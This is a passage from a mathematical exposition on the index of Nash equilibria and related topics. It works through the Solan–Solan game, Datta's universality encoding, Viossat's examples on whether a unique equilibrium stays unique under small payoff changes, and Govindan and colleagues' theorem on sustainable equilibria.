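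The difference comes from the Jacobian at the half-and-half profile. The derivatives of the three advantages with respect to z, x and y form a matrix with rows (0, 4, −4), (−4, 0, 4) and (4, −4, 0). Each row sums to zero, so the determinant is zero and the equilibrium is not regular. If all three players raise or lower their probability of a by the same small amount t, the linear terms cancel and each player's advantage from a is 4t². On this line of profiles, a is better than b for everyone except at the equilibrium, where the two tie. The bonus breaks that tie for player 1. The equilibrium resembles a point where the graph of a function touches the diagonal without crossing it.

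The equilibrium has index 0, because the bonus leaves a neighbourhood of it with no equilibria. McLennan derives the index of an empty region from the rule that a region's index is the sum of the indices of separate parts that contain all its fixed points. If there are no fixed points, the empty set can count as one part or as two, so the index equals twice itself and is therefore 0. Small payoff changes preserve the total index in the neighbourhood, so it was also 0 before the bonus.

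The penalty gives the same answer. The determinant of the Jacobian at any completely mixed profile is 128(x + y + z + xyz). With three unknown probabilities, the index of a regular equilibrium has the opposite sign to this determinant. The equilibrium where everyone plays a more than half the time therefore has index −1, and the one where everyone plays it less than half the time has index +1, so their indices sum to zero. The strict equilibrium (a, a, a) has index +1, which gives the whole game the required total of +1.

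As δ rises through 0, the two mixed equilibria merge and vanish, much as the real roots of a quadratic do when its discriminant changes sign. Abo, Portakal and Sodomaco (2025), in *A vector bundle approach to Nash equilibria*, study a discriminant for games. It is zero when the indifference equations have a repeated solution or infinitely many solutions, including solutions that are complex or not valid probabilities. For three players with two strategies each, it is a single polynomial of degree 6 in the payoffs. The games where it is zero form a hypersurface, a set with one dimension fewer than the space of games. A randomly chosen game almost never lies on this hypersurface, but the path traced by varying δ crosses it, and shifting the path slightly only moves the crossing. In two-player games with equal numbers of strategies, the corresponding set has two dimensions fewer than the space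 of games, so a typical path misses it.

### Calculating the index without changing the payoffs

In this game one bonus and some algebra are enough to find the index. In general, as Pahl points out, no rule says how small a payoff change must be to preserve the local total, or how to find every equilibrium that appears nearby. Pahl's method avoids the problem by working only with the original equations. It uses a formula that Eisenbud and Levine published in 1977 for isolated solutions of systems of equations:

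|index| = dim Q − 2 dim I.

Q consists of all power series in the unknowns, with two series treated as equal if they differ by a combination of the equations' left-hand sides with power series as coefficients. The formula requires Q to have finite dimension. I is the largest ideal in Q for which the product of any two elements is zero. An ideal is a set that contains all sums of its elements and all products of its elements with anything in Q.

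In the Solan–Solan game, the second and third equations give y = z/(1 + z) and x = z/(1 − z) in Q. Both fractions are power series in z, so every element of Q equals a power series in z alone. The first equation then becomes 3z²/(1 − z²) = 0. Multiplying by (1 − z²)/3 shows that z² is zero in Q, and so are all higher powers of z. Q therefore consists of the expressions α + βz with real α and β, and has dimension 2. The multiples of z form an ideal of dimension 1, and the product of any two of them is a multiple of z², which is zero. The index is therefore 2 − 2·1 = 0.

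The dimension of Q counts the solutions that meet at the equilibrium, including complex ones. A small penalty separates the two solutions into distinct equilibria, and a small bonus makes both complex. A regular equilibrium is a single solution, so Q contains only the constants and the formula gives 1 − 0 = 1. If the equations had reduced to z³ = 0, Q would have dimension 3 and the largest suitable ideal would be the multiples of z², so the index would be +1 or −1 even though the Jacobian determinant is zero.

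The formula also helps find the index of some equilibria that are not completely mixed or not isolated, because adding duplicate strategies or inferior replies leaves the index unchanged. If player 1 gains a third strategy that always gives a payoff of −1, the mixed equilibrium still has index 0, because player 1 earns 0 there, which makes the new strategy an inferior reply. If the new strategy instead duplicates player 1's even mixture, the isolated equilibrium becomes a segment of equivalent equilibria, and the segment has index 0.

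### When index 0 means that an equilibrium can disappear

An equilibrium with nonzero index is always payoff-robust, but index 0 does not in general imply that some small payoff change removes the equilibrium. Pahl proves this implication for an isolated completely mixed equilibrium whose Jacobian has rank at least the number of unknown probabilities minus one. The index of such an equilibrium is 0, +1 or −1.

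If the Jacobian has full rank, the equilibrium is regular. If its rank is one less than full, the proof uses the inverse function theorem to solve all but one of the indifference equations and write every unknown as a function of a single variable w, which leaves one equation, g(w) = 0. Near the equilibrium, g(w) behaves like a nonzero constant times wᵐ for some whole number m, because otherwise g would be zero everywhere nearby and the equilibrium would not be isolated.

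If m is odd, g changes sign at the equilibrium. The index is then +1 or −1, and a solution remains nearby after any sufficiently small payoff change. If m is even, g touches zero without crossing it, and the index is 0. A small bonus or penalty for one suitable pure strategy then adds a constant to the remaining equation, and if the constant has the right sign, no solution remains nearby. In the Solan–Solan game, w = z, g = 3z²/(1 − z²) and m = 2.

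Every isolated completely mixed equilibrium of a three-player game with two strategies each satisfies the rank condition. As above, x, y and z are the differences between the three probabilities and their equilibrium values. If one of them had no linear term in any equation, it would appear only in products with the others. Setting the others to zero would then solve every equation for any value of that variable, so the equilibrium would not be isolated. Each column of the Jacobian therefore has a nonzero entry. The diagonal entries are all zero, because a player's own probability does not affect the advantage of one of their strategies over the other. If the three columns were all multiples of a single vector, that vector would have a zero in every position, which is impossible because the columns are nonzero. The rank is therefore at least 2.

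### Why two players are different

In a two-player game, each player's indifference equations are linear in the other player's probabilities, so they cannot contain terms such as xy, which let two solutions meet in the Solan–Solan game. If a completely mixed equilibrium is isolated, each of these linear systems must have a unique solution. Each system therefore has at least as many equations as unknowns, so the players have the same number of strategies and both coefficient matrices are invertible. The Jacobian determinant is then nonzero, and the equilibrium is regular with index +1 or −1.

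*Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games* (2026) applies these ideas to populations of interacting species. In the Lotka–Volterra model, the growth rate of each species is a linear function of the population sizes. If the interaction matrix is invertible and the model has a steady state in which every species survives, that state corresponds to a payoff-robust, completely mixed equilibrium of a symmetric two-player game.

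Govindan, von Schemde and von Stengel proved in 2004 that every integer is the index of some equilibrium component in a two-player game, but the components they construct are neither single points nor completely mixed.

### Isolated equilibria with any index

With three players, every integer is the index of some isolated completely mixed equilibrium. The proof, which Pahl gives in full, starts from powers of a complex number c = x + iy. The square c² has real part x² − y² and imaginary part 2xy, which are both zero only at x = y = 0. When c travels once around a small circle about zero, c² travels around zero twice, so this solution has index 2. Similarly, cᵐ gives index m, and (x − iy)ᵐ gives index −m because it travels in the opposite direction. The equations x² = 0 and y = 0 give index 0.

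We still need a game whose indifference conditions reduce to these equations. An indifference condition cannot contain x² directly, because expected payoffs are linear in each player's own probabilities. Datta's *Universality of Nash Equilibria* solves this problem by using a second player's probabilities to store copies of x and intermediate results.

A small version of this construction works for c². Player 1 has three strategies, with probabilities 1/3 + x, 1/3 + y and the remainder. Player 2 also has three, with probabilities 1/3 + u, 1/3 + v and the remainder. Player 3 has five strategies. The first always pays 0, and the other four have expected payoffs of

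u − x, v − y, xu − yv and 2xv.

Each expression is linear in player 1's probabilities and in player 2's, so some payoff table produces it. Player 3 is indifferent among all five strategies only if u = x and v = y. The last two conditions then become x² − y² = 0 and 2xy = 0, so x = y = 0.

Players 1 and 2 each have two indifference conditions, which together can fix player 3's probabilities. For example, player 1's third strategy can always give a payoff of 0, while the first gives an expected payoff 1/5 less than the probability that player 3 plays the second of player 3's strategies. Player 1 is then indifferent between the two strategies only if that probability is 1/5. Three more conditions of this kind make player 3 mix evenly over all five strategies.

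The only completely mixed equilibrium is therefore the one in which every player mixes evenly. The last two of player 3's conditions have no linear terms, so the Jacobian's rank drops by two and the equilibrium can have an index other than 0, +1 or −1. In the index formula, Q is spanned by 1, x, y and x², so it has dimension 4. The largest suitable ideal consists of the multiples of x² and has dimension 1, so the index is 4 − 2 = 2, up to its sign. Replacing 2xv with −2xv reverses the sign, so one of the two games has an equilibrium of index +2 and the other has one of index −2. After a small generic payoff change, each of these equilibria splits into at least two, because regular equilibria have index +1 or −1.

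For higher powers, Datta uses Horner's rule, which evaluates a polynomial by repeatedly multiplying by the unknown and adding the next coefficient. For example, αx² + βx + γ can be written as (αx + β)x + γ. One of player 2's probabilities represents αx + β, scaled and shifted to make it a valid probability, and the next condition multiplies it by x. Each step multiplies one of player 1's unknowns by one of player 2's probabilities, so every condition has a form that expected payoffs can take.

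Datta proves the universality theorem by applying the same encoding to any system of polynomial equations, after rescaling the unknowns to fit within the range of probabilities. A second version of the theorem uses games with many players who have only two strategies each. In both versions, the equilibrium set has the same shape as the solution set, except that it may have extra dimensions, because some probabilities may remain free when there are more equations than unknowns. By a theorem of Nash and Tognoli, the possible shapes include every compact smooth manifold, such as a doughnut-shaped surface, possibly with these extra dimensions.

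Datta had already noted in 2003 that powers of a complex number give isolated equilibria of any positive degree. Pahl shows that this degree equals the game-theoretic index, that the encoding can preserve its sign, and that zero and negative integers also occur. The encoding also produces equilibria that are payoff-robust but not regular. From a degree-4 polynomial with a triple root, Pahl obtains a game in which the players have two, three and three strategies. The Jacobian's rank drops by one at the equilibrium, but m is 3, so the index is +1 or −1.

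### Can an equilibrium with index 0 survive?

Pahl leaves open whether a completely mixed equilibrium can have index 0 and still be payoff-robust. Hauk and Hurkens showed in 2002 that some continua of equilibria have both properties, but these continua are not completely mixed. An isolated example would need a Jacobian with rank at least two below full. It would also need at least three players, and if there are exactly three, at least one must have more than two strategies.

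A small change to a continuous map can always remove an isolated fixed point of index 0. Payoff changes are more restricted, because they can only add terms that are linear in each player's probabilities. Pahl believes that some isolated equilibrium of index 0 survives every small payoff change, but has not found an example.

Datta's encoding may not produce one, even from a polynomial system with a root that has index 0 but survives every small change to the coefficients, because the game has more payoffs than the polynomials have coefficients. In the game for c², for instance, the condition u − x = 0 makes player 2's probability equal to player 1's, but a small payoff change can add a multiple of xv or yu to this equation. Such changes could remove the equilibrium even if no small change to the original coefficients removes the root.

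## A three-player game whose unique equilibrium does not stay unique

In the Solan–Solan game, a bonus could remove the mixed equilibrium because the game had another equilibrium. A game's only equilibrium is always payoff-robust, because the game must still have an equilibrium after a small payoff change, and that equilibrium must lie close to the old one.

A small change in payoffs can turn a unique equilibrium into several. A unique equilibrium has index +1, and after a small change the indices of the equilibria near it must still sum to +1. The sum can come from one equilibrium of index +1, from two of index +1 and one of index −1, or from a whole segment of equilibria with index +1.

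Viossat (2009), in *Is having a unique equilibrium robust?*, gives an example with three players, which Eilon Solan provided.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 plays West | Player 3 plays East |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Left | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Top | Right | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Bottom | Left | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Bottom | Right | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Top, Left and West are the first strategies, and Bottom, Right and East are the second strategies. Player 1's choice is compared with player 3's, player 2's with player 1's, and player 3's with player 2's. A player gets 1 if one of the two choices is a first strategy and the other is a second strategy, and 0 otherwise, except that everyone gets 1 at (Top, Left, West).

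That profile is an equilibrium, since 1 is the highest payoff in the game. A player who switches to their second strategy makes a different choice from the player they watch, and still gets 1. Each player has an unused strategy that is also a best reply, so the equilibrium is not quasi-strict.

### Why there is only one equilibrium

Let x, y and z be the probabilities of Bottom, Right and East. Player 1 earns 1 − z from Bottom and z + (1 − y)(1 − z) from Top, so Bottom earns y(1 − z) − z more than Top. By symmetry, Right earns player 2 z(1 − x) − x more than the alternative, and East earns player 3 x(1 − y) − y more.

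If all three players mix, all three advantages are zero. The first equation then gives y > z, the second z > x and the third x > y, which is impossible.

Suppose instead that player 1 plays Top for sure. If y were positive, player 3 would strictly prefer West, and Bottom would then have an advantage of y, so player 1 would not play Top. So y = 0. Right's advantage is then z, so z must also be 0, which gives (Top, Left, West). If player 1 plays Bottom for sure, player 2 must play Left and player 3 must play East, but then player 1 would gain by switching to Top. The same reasoning applies to the other two players, so (Top, Left, West) is the only equilibrium.

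### How a small change produces more

Viossat lowers player 3's payoff at (Top, Left, East) from 1 to 1 − ε. The equilibria are now the profiles in which player 2 plays Left, player 3 plays West, and player 1 plays Bottom with any probability from 0 to ε/(1 + ε).

In the original game, player 1 loses nothing by playing Bottom as long as the others play Left and West, but player 3's response rules this out as an equilibrium. If player 1 plays Bottom with probability x, player 3's payoff from East exceeds the payoff from West by x, so player 3 abandons West. After the change, East's advantage is x − ε(1 − x), which is positive only if x exceeds ε/(1 + ε). Below that point, player 3 has no reason to switch to East, and player 1 remains indifferent.

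The segment depends on an exact tie in player 1's payoffs, but other small changes produce several isolated equilibria. Take a small positive number η, and change what each player earns from their second strategy when the player they watch uses a first strategy. Lower this payoff from 1 to 1 − 2η² if the remaining player also uses a first strategy, and raise it from 1 to 1 + 3η if the remaining player uses a second strategy. (Top, Left, West) is now strict. If everyone plays their second strategy with the same probability t, and r stands for the odds t/(1 − t), the advantage of the second strategy is

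−(1 − t)²(r − η)(r − 2η).

This is zero at r = η and r = 2η, which gives two more equilibria. With η = 0.01, the players use their second strategies with probability 1/101 at the first and 1/51 at the second. The game has no other equilibria. The strict equilibrium and the one at r = 2η have index +1, and the one at r = η has index −1. All three are regular, so they persist under any further change that is small enough. Every neighbourhood of the original game, which has one equilibrium, therefore contains a whole region of games with three.

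### Why a regular equilibrium stays unique

As in Battle of the Sexes, a small payoff change leaves exactly one equilibrium near a regular one, because unused strategies stay unused and the indifference equations still have a single solution nearby. If the regular equilibrium was the only one in the original game, the changed game also has only one.

*Nash Equilibria with Derangement Degree Probabilities* (2026) uses this argument for a version of Matching Pennies with any number of players. Each player except the last wants to match the next player, and the last wants to differ from the first. In the only equilibrium, everyone plays heads and tails with equal probability. Each player's advantage from heads depends on only one other player's probability of heads, so the Jacobian has one nonzero entry in each row and column and is invertible. The game therefore still has only one equilibrium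 after small payoff changes.

Regularity is sufficient for this but not necessary. Kojima, Okada and Shindoh, in *Strongly Stable Equilibrium Points of N-Person Noncooperative Games* (1985), call an equilibrium strongly stable if, roughly, it changes continuously and uniquely under every small payoff change. This is exactly the condition for a lone equilibrium to stay unique. They give a three-player game with a strongly stable equilibrium that is not quasi-strict, and therefore not regular.

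### Two-player games

In two-player games, a unique equilibrium stays unique when payoffs change slightly. Jansen proved this in *Regularity and Stability of Equilibrium Points of Bimatrix Games* (1981), along with a theorem that explains it: an isolated equilibrium of a two-player game is payoff-robust if and only if it is regular. A unique equilibrium is both isolated and payoff-robust, so it is regular.

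A more direct proof starts from the fact that a unique equilibrium of a two-player game is quasi-strict. This also follows from *Bimatrix games have quasi-strict equilibria* (1999), where Norde later proved that every two-player game has a quasi-strict equilibrium. In a nearby game, every equilibrium is close to the old one, so it uses every strategy the old one used. Strategies that were inferior replies are still inferior. Every equilibrium of the nearby game therefore uses exactly the same strategies as the old one and is quasi-strict.

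Suppose the nearby game has two equilibria that differ in player 2's strategy. Both strategies make player 1 indifferent among the strategies player 1 uses. Because player 1's payoffs are linear in player 2's probabilities, so does every point on the line through them. If we move along this line until one of player 2's positive probabilities reaches zero or one of player 1's unused strategies becomes a best reply, the point we reach still forms an equilibrium with player 1's strategy from the first equilibrium. But this equilibrium either uses fewer strategies or is not quasi-strict, which is a contradiction.

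With three players, the indifference conditions contain products of probabilities, so the argument about the line fails. Viossat's game shows that the argument's starting point fails too. Three-player games without a quasi-strict equilibrium were already known, but those Viossat found in the literature had several equilibria.

Even with two players, the result covers only games with exactly one equilibrium among all profiles. Viossat gives a two-player game with three equilibria, where a tiny change to one cell leaves two or four, depending on the sign of the change. Viossat also gives a symmetric game with only one symmetric equilibrium, that is, one in which both players use the same strategy. After a small symmetric payoff change, the game has three symmetric equilibria. The original one is not quasi-strict, and Viossat proves that a unique symmetric equilibrium stays unique under such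 changes if it is quasi-strict.

### Unique correlated equilibria

Viossat's main theorem holds for any number of players but requires a unique correlated equilibrium, which is a stronger condition than a unique Nash equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, introduced by Robert Aumann in 1974, a mediator draws a pure strategy profile from a known probability distribution and tells each player only their own strategy. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from the recommendation, given what it reveals about the others' choices. Nash equilibria are the special case in which the recommendations are independent, so a game's only correlated equilibrium is also its only Nash equilibrium.

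Viossat's three-player game has more than one correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator picks, with equal probability, one of the six profiles in which some players use their first strategy and others their second. A player told to use the first strategy gets a payoff of 1 with probability 2/3 by obeying and 1/3 by switching. A player told to use the second gets 1 with probability 2/3 either way, so nobody gains by disobeying.

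The theorem is that if a game has a unique correlated equilibrium, so does every game sufficiently close to it, and the players use the same pure strategies in both equilibria. The proof relies on the conditions for a correlated equilibrium being linear in the probabilities of the strategy profiles, however many players there are. The correlated equilibria therefore form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners.

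The crucial lemma is that a unique correlated equilibrium σ is a quasi-strict Nash equilibrium. Its proof uses results by Nau and McCardle and by Myerson about rules for replacing each player's pure strategies, possibly at random. By linear duality, there are rules for which the sum of the players' gains, each computed by applying that player's rule while the others stay put, is nonnegative at every pure profile. The sum is positive if the profile has probability zero in every correlated equilibrium. Myerson's work also implies that some Nash equilibrium is unchanged by all these rules, and this must be σ because the game has no other Nash equilibrium.

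Suppose one player switches to a strategy that σ does not use, while the others continue to play σ. Every profile that can result has probability zero in σ, the only correlated equilibrium, so the sum of the gains is positive. The other players' rules leave their strategies unchanged, so those players gain nothing. The whole gain must therefore go to the player who switched, so this player has a better strategy than the unused one, which makes the unused one an inferior reply.

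As in the two-player proof, quasi-strictness means that a nearby game has a quasi-strict Nash equilibrium that uses the same strategies as σ. This equilibrium satisfies the same correlated-equilibrium conditions with equality as σ does, and the rest strictly. A second corner of the nearby game's polytope would have to satisfy one of the remaining conditions with equality. But the polytopes shrink to the single point σ as the games approach the original, so once the games are close enough, those conditions hold strictly throughout the polytope and it has no second corner.

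The theorem applies to almost all two-player zero-sum games, and to every game that can be solved by repeatedly deleting dominated strategies. It can't apply if three or more players mix, because a unique correlated equilibrium is either pure or has exactly two players mixing (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, *Extreme Equilibria*, 2026).

The three-player version of Matching Pennies above has a robustly unique Nash equilibrium but more than one correlated equilibrium. Suppose the mediator chooses at random among the four profiles with an even number of tails. Each player's recommendation then reveals nothing about any other single player's choice. Since each player's payoff depends on the choice of only one other player, heads and tails remain equally good, and everyone is willing to follow the recommendation.

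### Quasi-strictness is not enough

Viossat left open whether a unique Nash equilibrium stays unique if it is quasi-strict. With six players it need not, as three linked versions of Matching Pennies show. Each player chooses heads or tails, and aᵢ is player i's probability of heads minus 1/2. The advantage of heads over tails is

- a₂ for player 1, a₄ for player 3 and a₆ for player 5;
- a₁ − a₃ for player 4 and a₁ − a₅ for player 6;
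- −a₁a₃a₅ for player 2.

If a₃ were above a₁, player 4 would play tails, so player 3 would too, and a₃ would be at its minimum, which is a contradiction. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that a₃ cannot be below a₁. So a₃ = a₁, and likewise a₅ = a₁, which makes player 2's advantage −a₁³. If a₁ were positive, player 2 would play tails and so would player 1, making a₁ negative. A negative a₁ leads to a contradiction in the same way, so a₁ = 0. The only equilibrium therefore has everyone mixing evenly, and it is quasi-strict because every strategy is used.

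Adding δa₁ to player 2's advantage, for a small positive δ, changes it to a₁(δ − a₁²). The game then has three equilibria, with a₁ equal to 0, √δ and −√δ. The original equilibrium was not regular, because player 2's indifference equation had no linear terms, which made the Jacobian determinant zero.

### Choosing an equilibrium that stays selected

A selection argument changes the payoffs slightly so that a chosen profile becomes the only equilibrium. If that equilibrium is regular, the game still has exactly one equilibrium after further small changes, although it may move slightly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a duplicate strategy, a bonus of ε for D makes (D, D) strict and therefore regular. D stays better than D′ as long as every further payoff change is smaller than ε/2, so a smaller bonus makes the selection robust only to smaller changes.

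Uniqueness implies regularity in two-player games, but with three or more players, regularity needs to be checked separately. If the selected equilibrium is not regular, an arbitrarily small further change in payoffs may introduce other equilibria, though only close to the selected one.

A second payoff change can sometimes fix the problem. In Viossat's game, we can give every player a bonus c for using their first strategy. The advantages of the three second strategies now sum to −(xy + yz + zx) − 3c, which is negative, so the players cannot all be mixing. If c is small, the earlier argument still rules out the other cases, so (Top, Left, West) remains the only equilibrium, and it is now strict.

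Regularity protects a selected equilibrium against payoff changes that all players know about, but private uncertainty about payoffs is a harder test. Einy, Haimanko and Lagziel (2019), in *Strong Robustness to Incomplete Information and the Uniqueness of a Correlated Equilibrium*, consider players who each know that their own payoffs are very probably those of the original game. They show that, under some continuity requirements on payoffs, every equilibrium of the game with this uncertainty produces nearly the same distribution of actions as a given Nash equilibrium exactly when that Nash equilibrium is the original game's only correlated equilibrium. By the theorem of Rudov and colleagues, a selected equilibrium in which three or more players mix can never meet this condition.

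## Coordination games: making one isolated equilibrium unique by adding worse strategies

Adding strategies to Battle of the Sexes can leave it with only one of its three equilibria. Small payoff changes can't do this, because all three equilibria are regular and so persist under such changes. The new strategies can be inferior replies to the equilibrium that remains, so players who expect that equilibrium have no reason to use them. Whether an isolated equilibrium can be made unique in this way depends only on its index.

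### Conventions and sustainable equilibria

Myerson (1996), in *Sustainable equilibria in culturally familiar games*, called an equilibrium sustainable if it could last as a social norm. If many people in a society have already played Battle of the Sexes, a new pair can expect each other to follow the local norm. Either pure equilibrium could be that norm, but the mixed equilibrium seems unlikely to be.

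*On Sustainable Equilibria*, by Govindan and colleagues, recounts that Myerson rejected some existing concepts that also select the two pure equilibria. He rejected evolutionary stability because many games have no evolutionarily stable strategy, which is one that does better against every nearby strategy than that strategy does against itself. He also rejected persistent equilibria, which Kalai and Samet introduced in 1984, because they can change when a game gains a duplicate strategy. Myerson conjectured that the index would help identify sustainable equilibria, apparently without knowing that an index theory for games already existed.

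Josef Hofbauer later turned the idea into a definition based on two assumptions. The first is that if a game has only one equilibrium, that equilibrium is sustainable. The second is that whether an equilibrium is sustainable depends only on the best replies to it, so adding or deleting inferior replies makes no difference. An equilibrium is therefore sustainable if adding or deleting inferior replies to it can make it the game's only equilibrium.

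The definition does not allow deleting an unused strategy that is also a best reply. In the game that pays both players 1 at (A, A) and 0 elsewhere, deleting A for both players would leave (B, B) as the only equilibrium, although A is never worse than B and sometimes better. Such deletions can also make a unique equilibrium lose its uniqueness. In Viossat's three-player game, deleting Bottom and East leaves player 2 indifferent between Left and Right, so the unique equilibrium becomes part of a segment of equilibria. Govindan and colleagues give another three-player game in which deleting unused best replies turns a unique equilibrium into one with index −1.

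### Enlarging Battle of the Sexes

Govindan and colleagues give each player one extra strategy, X for player 1 and Y for player 2.

| | Left | Right | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | −2, 4 |
| X | 1, 0 | 4, −2 | −1, −1 |

Player 1 earns 1, 4 and −1 from X against left, right and Y, but only 0, 2 and −2 from bottom, so X strictly dominates bottom, meaning it earns more whatever player 2 does. Y likewise strictly dominates right for player 2, with payoffs of 1, 4 and −1 instead of 0, 3 and −2. Therefore, no equilibrium can use bottom or right.

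Without bottom and right, top strictly dominates X for player 1, with payoffs of 3 and 0 instead of 1 and −1. Left strictly dominates Y for player 2, with payoffs of 2 and 0 instead of 1 and −1. Only (top, left) remains. Both new strategies are inferior replies at this equilibrium, since player 1 would get 1 instead of 3 by switching to X, and player 2 would get 1 instead of 2 by switching to Y.

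The same method works for any strict equilibrium of any finite game. Each player gets one new strategy that strictly dominates all their pure strategies except the one they use at the equilibrium. After the dominated strategies are eliminated, the equilibrium strategy strictly dominates the new one. Both pure equilibria of Battle of the Sexes are strict, so both are sustainable.

### Making a mixed equilibrium unique

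Domination cannot single out a completely mixed equilibrium in this way, because every original strategy must remain in use. Govindan and colleagues give an example that uses another method. Two players choose among three options, and both get 10 if they choose the same one and 0 otherwise. As in the version with payoffs of 1, the game has seven equilibria, and the one where both players mix evenly over all three options has index +1. The larger game below adds columns X, Y and Z for player 2.

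| | Left | Centre | Right | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 11 | 10, 5 | 0, −10 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 0, −10 | 0, 11 | 10, 5 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 10, 5 | 0, −10 | 0, 11 |

If player 1 mixes evenly, each new column gives player 2 an average of (11 − 10 + 5)/3 = 2, while each old column gives 10/3, so the new columns are worse replies to the uniform mixture. But at each pure equilibrium of the original game, player 2 gains by switching to a new column. At (top, left), for example, switching to X gives player 2 11 instead of 10. Player 1's best reply to X is bottom, player 2's best reply to bottom is Z, and the best replies then cycle through middle and Y back to top.

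To show that no other equilibrium remains, let p, q and r be the probabilities of top, middle and bottom. The game has a rotational symmetry that moves each row to the next, so we can assume that p is at least as large as q and r. Player 2 earns 10p from left.

Suppose q < p. Centre earns 10q and Z earns −10p + 5q + 11r, which is at most 6p. Both are less than 10p, so player 2 uses neither. Middle gives player 1 a positive payoff only against those two columns, and some other row must earn a positive payoff, so player 1 never plays middle. With q = 0, X gives player 2 a payoff of 11p + 5r, more than any other column. Player 2 therefore plays X and player 1 plays bottom, which contradicts the assumption that top is at least as likely as bottom.

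Now suppose that q equals p but r is smaller. Right earns 10r and X earns p + 5r, both less than 10p, so player 2 uses neither. Player 1 then has no reason to play bottom, so r = 0. Y now earns 16p, more than any other column, so player 2 plays Y. Player 1's only best reply is top, which contradicts q = p.

The only remaining possibility is p = q = r = 1/3. Player 2 then avoids the new columns, and player 1 is willing to mix over all three rows only if player 2 plays left, centre and right equally often.

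The three columns come from a geometric method for two-player games. *A geometric-combinatorial approach to index and stability in bimatrix games* (von Schemde, 2004) represents a game as a simplex (a triangle, if player 1 has three strategies) cut into smaller simplices according to player 2's best replies. It then divides each piece into regions according to player 1's best replies.

### The theorem

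Govindan and colleagues proved that an equilibrium of a finite game can be made unique by adding finitely many strategies that are inferior replies to it if and only if the equilibrium is isolated and has index +1. Arndt von Schemde and Bernhard von Stengel had already proved this for nondegenerate two-player games in *Strategic Characterization of the Index of an Equilibrium* (2008).

One direction follows quickly from the properties of the index. Suppose that σ is an equilibrium of a game G, and that adding inferior replies to σ produces a larger game in which σ is the only equilibrium.

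If σ were not isolated in G, there would be other equilibria of G arbitrarily close to it. At profiles close enough to σ, the added strategies still earn strictly less than the best original ones, so the nearby equilibria would also be equilibria of the larger game. This contradicts the uniqueness of σ. Deleting inferior replies would not remove these equilibria, because the strategies they use are best replies to σ and the definition does not allow deleting them.

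Since σ is the only equilibrium of the larger game, its index there is +1. After a small generic payoff change, the equilibria near σ in the larger game still do not use the added strategies, so they are also the equilibria near σ in the changed version of G. Each is regular, and the sign of its index depends only on the strategies it uses, so its index is the same in both games. The index of σ in each game is the sum of these indices, so σ also has index +1 in G.

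The mixed equilibrium of Battle of the Sexes has index −1, so another equilibrium will always remain, no matter how many inferior replies we add.

### Removing the other fixed points

For the converse, take an isolated equilibrium σ with index +1. The indices of all the other equilibria sum to 0. The fixed points of Nash's 1951 map are the equilibria, and the proof changes the map outside a neighborhood of σ until σ is the only fixed point.

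In a simple coordination game, two players each choose L or R and get 1 if they match. If both play L with probability x, Nash's map has fixed points at x = 0, 1/2 and 1. To keep only x = 1, we can leave the map unchanged above 2/3 and replace it below 2/3 with the constant 7/10, its value at 2/3. The new map's graph then stays above the diagonal until x = 1.

No such alteration can keep only x = 1/2, which has index −1. The graph lies below the diagonal just to the left of 1/2, but it cannot lie below the diagonal at x = 0, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere else.

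In higher dimensions, we can picture the map as an arrow from each profile to its image, so the arrow at a fixed point has length zero. The arrows near σ must stay as they are. We can fill the rest of the space with arrows of nonzero length if the indices of the original fixed points there sum to 0, by the Hopf extension theorem from topology.

### Turning the new map into a game

To turn the altered map into a game, Govindan and colleagues first convert it into bonuses for pure strategies. The bonuses depend on the strategy profile and are zero near σ. No profile except σ is an equilibrium when the players receive the bonuses assigned to it. In the matching game, if x is at most 2/3, the bonus raises the payoff from L slightly above the best payoff available without bonuses, so L is strictly better than R. The bonus falls to zero as x rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

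These bonuses cannot simply go into the original table, because the original strategies must keep their payoffs. The proof therefore attaches them to new strategies, which combine a mixed strategy from a fine grid with a bet that another player is departing from σ. Let σₘ(s) be the probability with which player m uses a strategy s at σ, and let τₘ(s) be the probability with which m actually uses it. For a suitable small number ε, any other player can bet on a shortfall in s and receive

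1 − τₘ(s)/(σₘ(s) − ε).

This is positive if m plays s with probability less than σₘ(s) − ε, and negative if m plays σₘ. The payoff from not betting is 0.

If the players are at σ, every bet loses, so nobody bets and the original payoffs apply. At any other equilibrium of the original game, everyone wants to bet. The bonuses then take effect, and the profile is no longer an equilibrium.

Two further devices make this work in a finite table. First, a small penalty makes each player mix only among neighbouring grid points, so that the bonuses there are accurate. Second, each player must also copy the next player's strategy, and is penalised for copying it wrongly. This copy determines the next player's bonus, so that players' own choices don't alter their own bonuses.

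### Where the proof needs isolation

The bets work only if, at every other equilibrium, each player can bet on someone else who departs from σ. This requires at least two players to depart, because if only one did, that player would have nobody to bet on.

Isolation guarantees this. Suppose another equilibrium τ differed from σ only in player 1's strategy. Player 1's strategies at σ and τ would both be best replies to the same strategies of the others, so every mixture of the two would be as well. Each other player's strategy would be a best reply at both σ and τ and, because payoffs are linear in player 1's strategy, at every point on the segment between them. The whole segment would consist of equilibria, so σ would not be isolated.

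A single positive ε works for all the other equilibria. Otherwise, there would be a sequence of them that came arbitrarily close to having only one player depart from σ. Some subsequence would converge to an equilibrium that either is σ or differs from σ in only one player's strategy, and isolation excludes both. Isolation is the only consequence of regularity that the proof uses.

The general proof gives no upper bound on the number of added strategies, because the Hopf theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists without giving its size. For two-player games, von Schemde and von Stengel need to add strategies for only one player, and they add at most three times the number of pure strategies in the original game.

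### Games without a sustainable equilibrium

If all equilibria of a game are regular, at least one has index +1 and is sustainable. Other games may have no sustainable equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a duplicate strategy, every equilibrium lies on a segment, so none can be made unique by adding inferior replies. Adding one duplicate thus makes the game's only equilibrium unsustainable, even though Myerson had rejected persistent equilibria because they are sensitive to duplicates.

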